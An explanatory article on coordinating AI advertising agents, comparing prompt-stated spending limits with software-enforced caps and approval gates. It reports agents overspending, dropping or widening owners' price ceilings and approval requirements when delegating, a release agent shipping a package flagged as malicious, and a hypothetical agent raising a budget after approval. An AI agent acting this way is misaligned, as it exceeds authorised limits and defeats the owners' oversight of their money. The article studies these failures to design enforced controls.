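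The hand-designed team had a coordinator written in ordinary Python. One agent turned the question into a structured list. The Python program sent each investor's part to an agent that found the prices and another that did the sums, then compared the dates itself. A coordinator like this can't skip an investor or fail to stop when the task is finished. The shoe firm could use the same design. A language model might summarise what happened on each platform, but comparing marginal returns and adding up budgets are arithmetic, so it makes sense to leave them to code.

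### What advertising coordinators decide

Spotify's *Our Multi-Agent Architecture for Smarter Advertising* describes a system that has several agents but leaves the most important decisions to others. A router works out which details an advertiser's written request contains, and separate agents then extract the goal, audience, budget and dates, often in parallel. A planning agent uses these details to recommend groups of ads, based on past campaigns of similar size and length. Spotify says this takes 5–10 seconds, compared with 15–30 minutes by hand.

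The budget agent converts phrases such as "5k" or "€10,000" into a number the software can use, but doesn't decide how much to spend. The planning agent influences how the money is used by recommending one group of ads for a budget of up to €1,000 and four or five for a budget above €15,000. It follows fixed rules for this, much like Jwalapuram and colleagues' Python program. But it recommends only ads on Spotify, so it can't recommend spending the money elsewhere when that would do more good. Spotify reports that planning is faster, but leaves testing whether the plans perform better to future work.

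Amazon's coordinator has more control over money. PPC Land reported in November 2025 that Amazon had merged its tools for sponsored product, display and television ads into one Campaign Manager. Its Full-Funnel Campaigns feature could set up and adjust ads of all these types from one request and recommend budgets. In the 2026 version, according to Brinsa's *Amazon Becomes Seller, Planner and Grader*, the software also moves money between ad types within the advertiser's budget. It therefore controls how spending is divided within Amazon, but not how much the advertiser spends on Google or Meta.

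The industry is also writing standards so that agents from different companies can work together. IAB Tech Lab, its technical standards body, released a draft called the Agentic RTB Framework in November 2025. An ad auction now takes several hundred milliseconds because messages travel between companies' data centres. The framework lets the companies' programs run side by side in sealed software containers, so that a fraud checker, for example, could inspect an ad slot before another company's program bids on it. This makes the exchange faster and protects each company's code, but it would not correct an agent's bad budget, and the agent would spend the money faster.

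The Ad Context Protocol, launched a month earlier by a separate group, aims to give buying and selling agents a common technical standard across advertising platforms. Agents can use a common format to send each other budgets, but the seller's agent can't use it to check whether the buyer's agent has the owner's permission to spend that much, or whether a second agent has already promised the same money to someone else. The advertising veteran Ari Paparo supported some of the automation but doubted that agents could overcome the business obstacles to automated media buying, such as sellers' reluctance to reveal prices.

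Version 3.0 of IAB Tech Lab's Agentic Advertising Management Protocols, a newer draft, comes closer to dealing with authority. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) describes how sellers would use it to list their products and answer a buyer's brief in a format that agents can compare. He also cites an executive at Onetag, which is adopting the protocols, who says they include approval gates and price checks for certain commercial actions. An approval gate can stop an unauthorised purchase, but the buyer still has to decide who gives approval and how to divide the budget among its agents.

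Advertisers have been cautious about handing over these decisions. PPC Land reported in 2025 that agents mostly gave advice, and LG Ad Solutions said none of the agents it had designed would handle money. A year later, according to Brinsa, the agency group dentsu had tried an agent on live campaigns, including setting them up, while an executive at Omnicom said buyers were building trust in agents before letting them make budget decisions.

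### A spending limit in a prompt and one in software

Suppose the shoe firm's prompt tells the search agent to spend no more than $1,000 a day. The limit is one of many pieces of text that affect what the model does next. The model will usually follow it, but the agent could still order $1,200 of ads if it loses track of earlier spending, misreads a currency or finds a later instruction that seems more important.

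When the limit is in software, the program that executes orders first adds the price of each new one to what the agent has already spent. It refuses the order if the total is above $1,000, whatever the agent has read or concluded. Brinsa calls the written instruction a request and the platform's cap a control, and notes that only the cap still holds when the prompt is bad.

Written limits are especially unreliable when one agent passes a task to another. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs of agents working for different owners. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents that delegated work often dropped, narrowed or widened the owner's conditions, including price ceilings and approval requirements. In one software-release test, a security agent marked a package as malicious and told the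 others to block it, but the release agent shipped it anyway. The warning was only a message, and the system had no mechanism to hold the release in response.

Factual claims had the same problem. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's claim against a source. Agents made checks only where the system enforced them. The study shows that these failures occur, but its design doesn't allow a reliable estimate of how often each occurs with a particular model.

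A human approval step needs the same enforcement. Brinsa suggests testing whether a campaign can go live before the human approves it, since approval is only advisory if it can. The system should also require approval again after any material change to the campaign. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a $100 campaign and then raise its budget.

Even a software limit can fail if several agents share it. Suppose $100 is left in the budget and all three agents check the balance at the same moment. Each finds $100 and spends it, which puts the firm $200 over its limit. As with Amazon's DNS Enactors, the check is out of date by the time the agent acts. The solution is to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step that no other agent can interrupt.

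The shoe firm can't do this across Google, Meta and Amazon, because no single program approves every purchase. It has to set a separate cap on each platform and make sure the caps add up to no more than $3,000. To move $500 from search to social, the coordinator should lower the search cap, confirm that the change has taken effect and that the money is unspent, and only then raise the social cap. If it raises the social cap first, both agents can spend the same $500.

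A limit also doesn't ensure that the agents spend well. Even a perfectly enforced limit on the shared pot wouldn't have stopped the morning rush. It mainly contains the damage when agents overspend, which they do in practice. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including agents stuck in loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets.

### The case against a central coordinator

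Coordination takes time and computing. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, to about 69 turns with six agents and 157 with ten, compared with about 7 for a single agent. These are extrapolations from small teams. Anthropic's widely cited figure, that teams use 15 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), compares teams with an ordinary chat, so it overstates how many more tokens a team uses than a single agent. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites Anthropic's figure when recommending that developers use one agent unless a task has a search phase that clearly benefits from working in parallel.

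A coordinator written in ordinary code avoids most of this overhead, but it still loses local information. The shoe firm's search agent has a fraction of a second to bid, so it can't send its estimates for every search to a coordinator and wait for an answer. Instead, the coordinator receives a summary, perhaps of yesterday's sales and spending, which may leave out a crucial fact, as the phone agent's summary did.

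This is a good reason for the coordinator to decide as little as possible. It can set each agent's budget, or a common shadow price for an extra dollar, and leave the bids to the agents. Deng and colleagues' theorem supports this division of work for advertising, at least when days are alike and each autobidder works as intended. Minecraft teams failed partly because the coordinator split up a task that one agent could have handled with all the information available to it.

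A central coordinator is also a single point of failure. If it reads $3,000 as $30,000, all three agents receive budgets ten times too large, and none has reason to object. Peer-to-peer agents might catch the mistake, but they can also persuade one another to abandon a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from the group suppressed an accurate minority view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

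The coordinator may not need to be the most capable agent, which makes it easier to use something simple and predictable. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web research, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher than teams with the roles reversed. This was true for all three companies' models, though the differences were small and the workers were not competing for money.

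Ownership of the coordinator is a more serious problem in advertising. Spotify writes that its agents "optimize jointly for advertiser goals and Spotify's business constraints", and gives "protect video inventory" as part of an example goal. Those are reasonable aims for a company with limited ad space to sell, but the advertiser doesn't necessarily share them. If a cheap video slot would suit the advertiser but Spotify would rather keep it for someone else, the planning agent has to weigh both goals, and the advertiser sees only the recommendation. The doubts about whether a platform's autobidder serves its customers apply more strongly to a coordinator, because it also chooses which ads to buy and how to divide the money.

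A seller's coordinator is also biased, even if nobody intends it, because it can move money only among the seller's own ads. Suppose the last $500 the shoe firm spends on Amazon brings 8 sales and would bring 14 on Meta. Amazon's software may raise the result to 10 sales by moving that $500 from display ads to sponsored products, but it can't move the money to Meta. An advertiser that looks only at Amazon's report will see a gain of 2 sales and won't know that it could have gained 6.

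The firm can avoid this by running the coordinator itself, with the platforms' agents below it and a hard cap on each. It would still need sales figures that the platforms don't control. Rival firms have no common owner to install a coordinator. In a shared environment like the one Reid and colleagues describe, a coordinator could enforce rules that all the organisations had accepted, but it couldn't make the boot firm leave a slot to the sandal firm unless both had agreed to give it that power.
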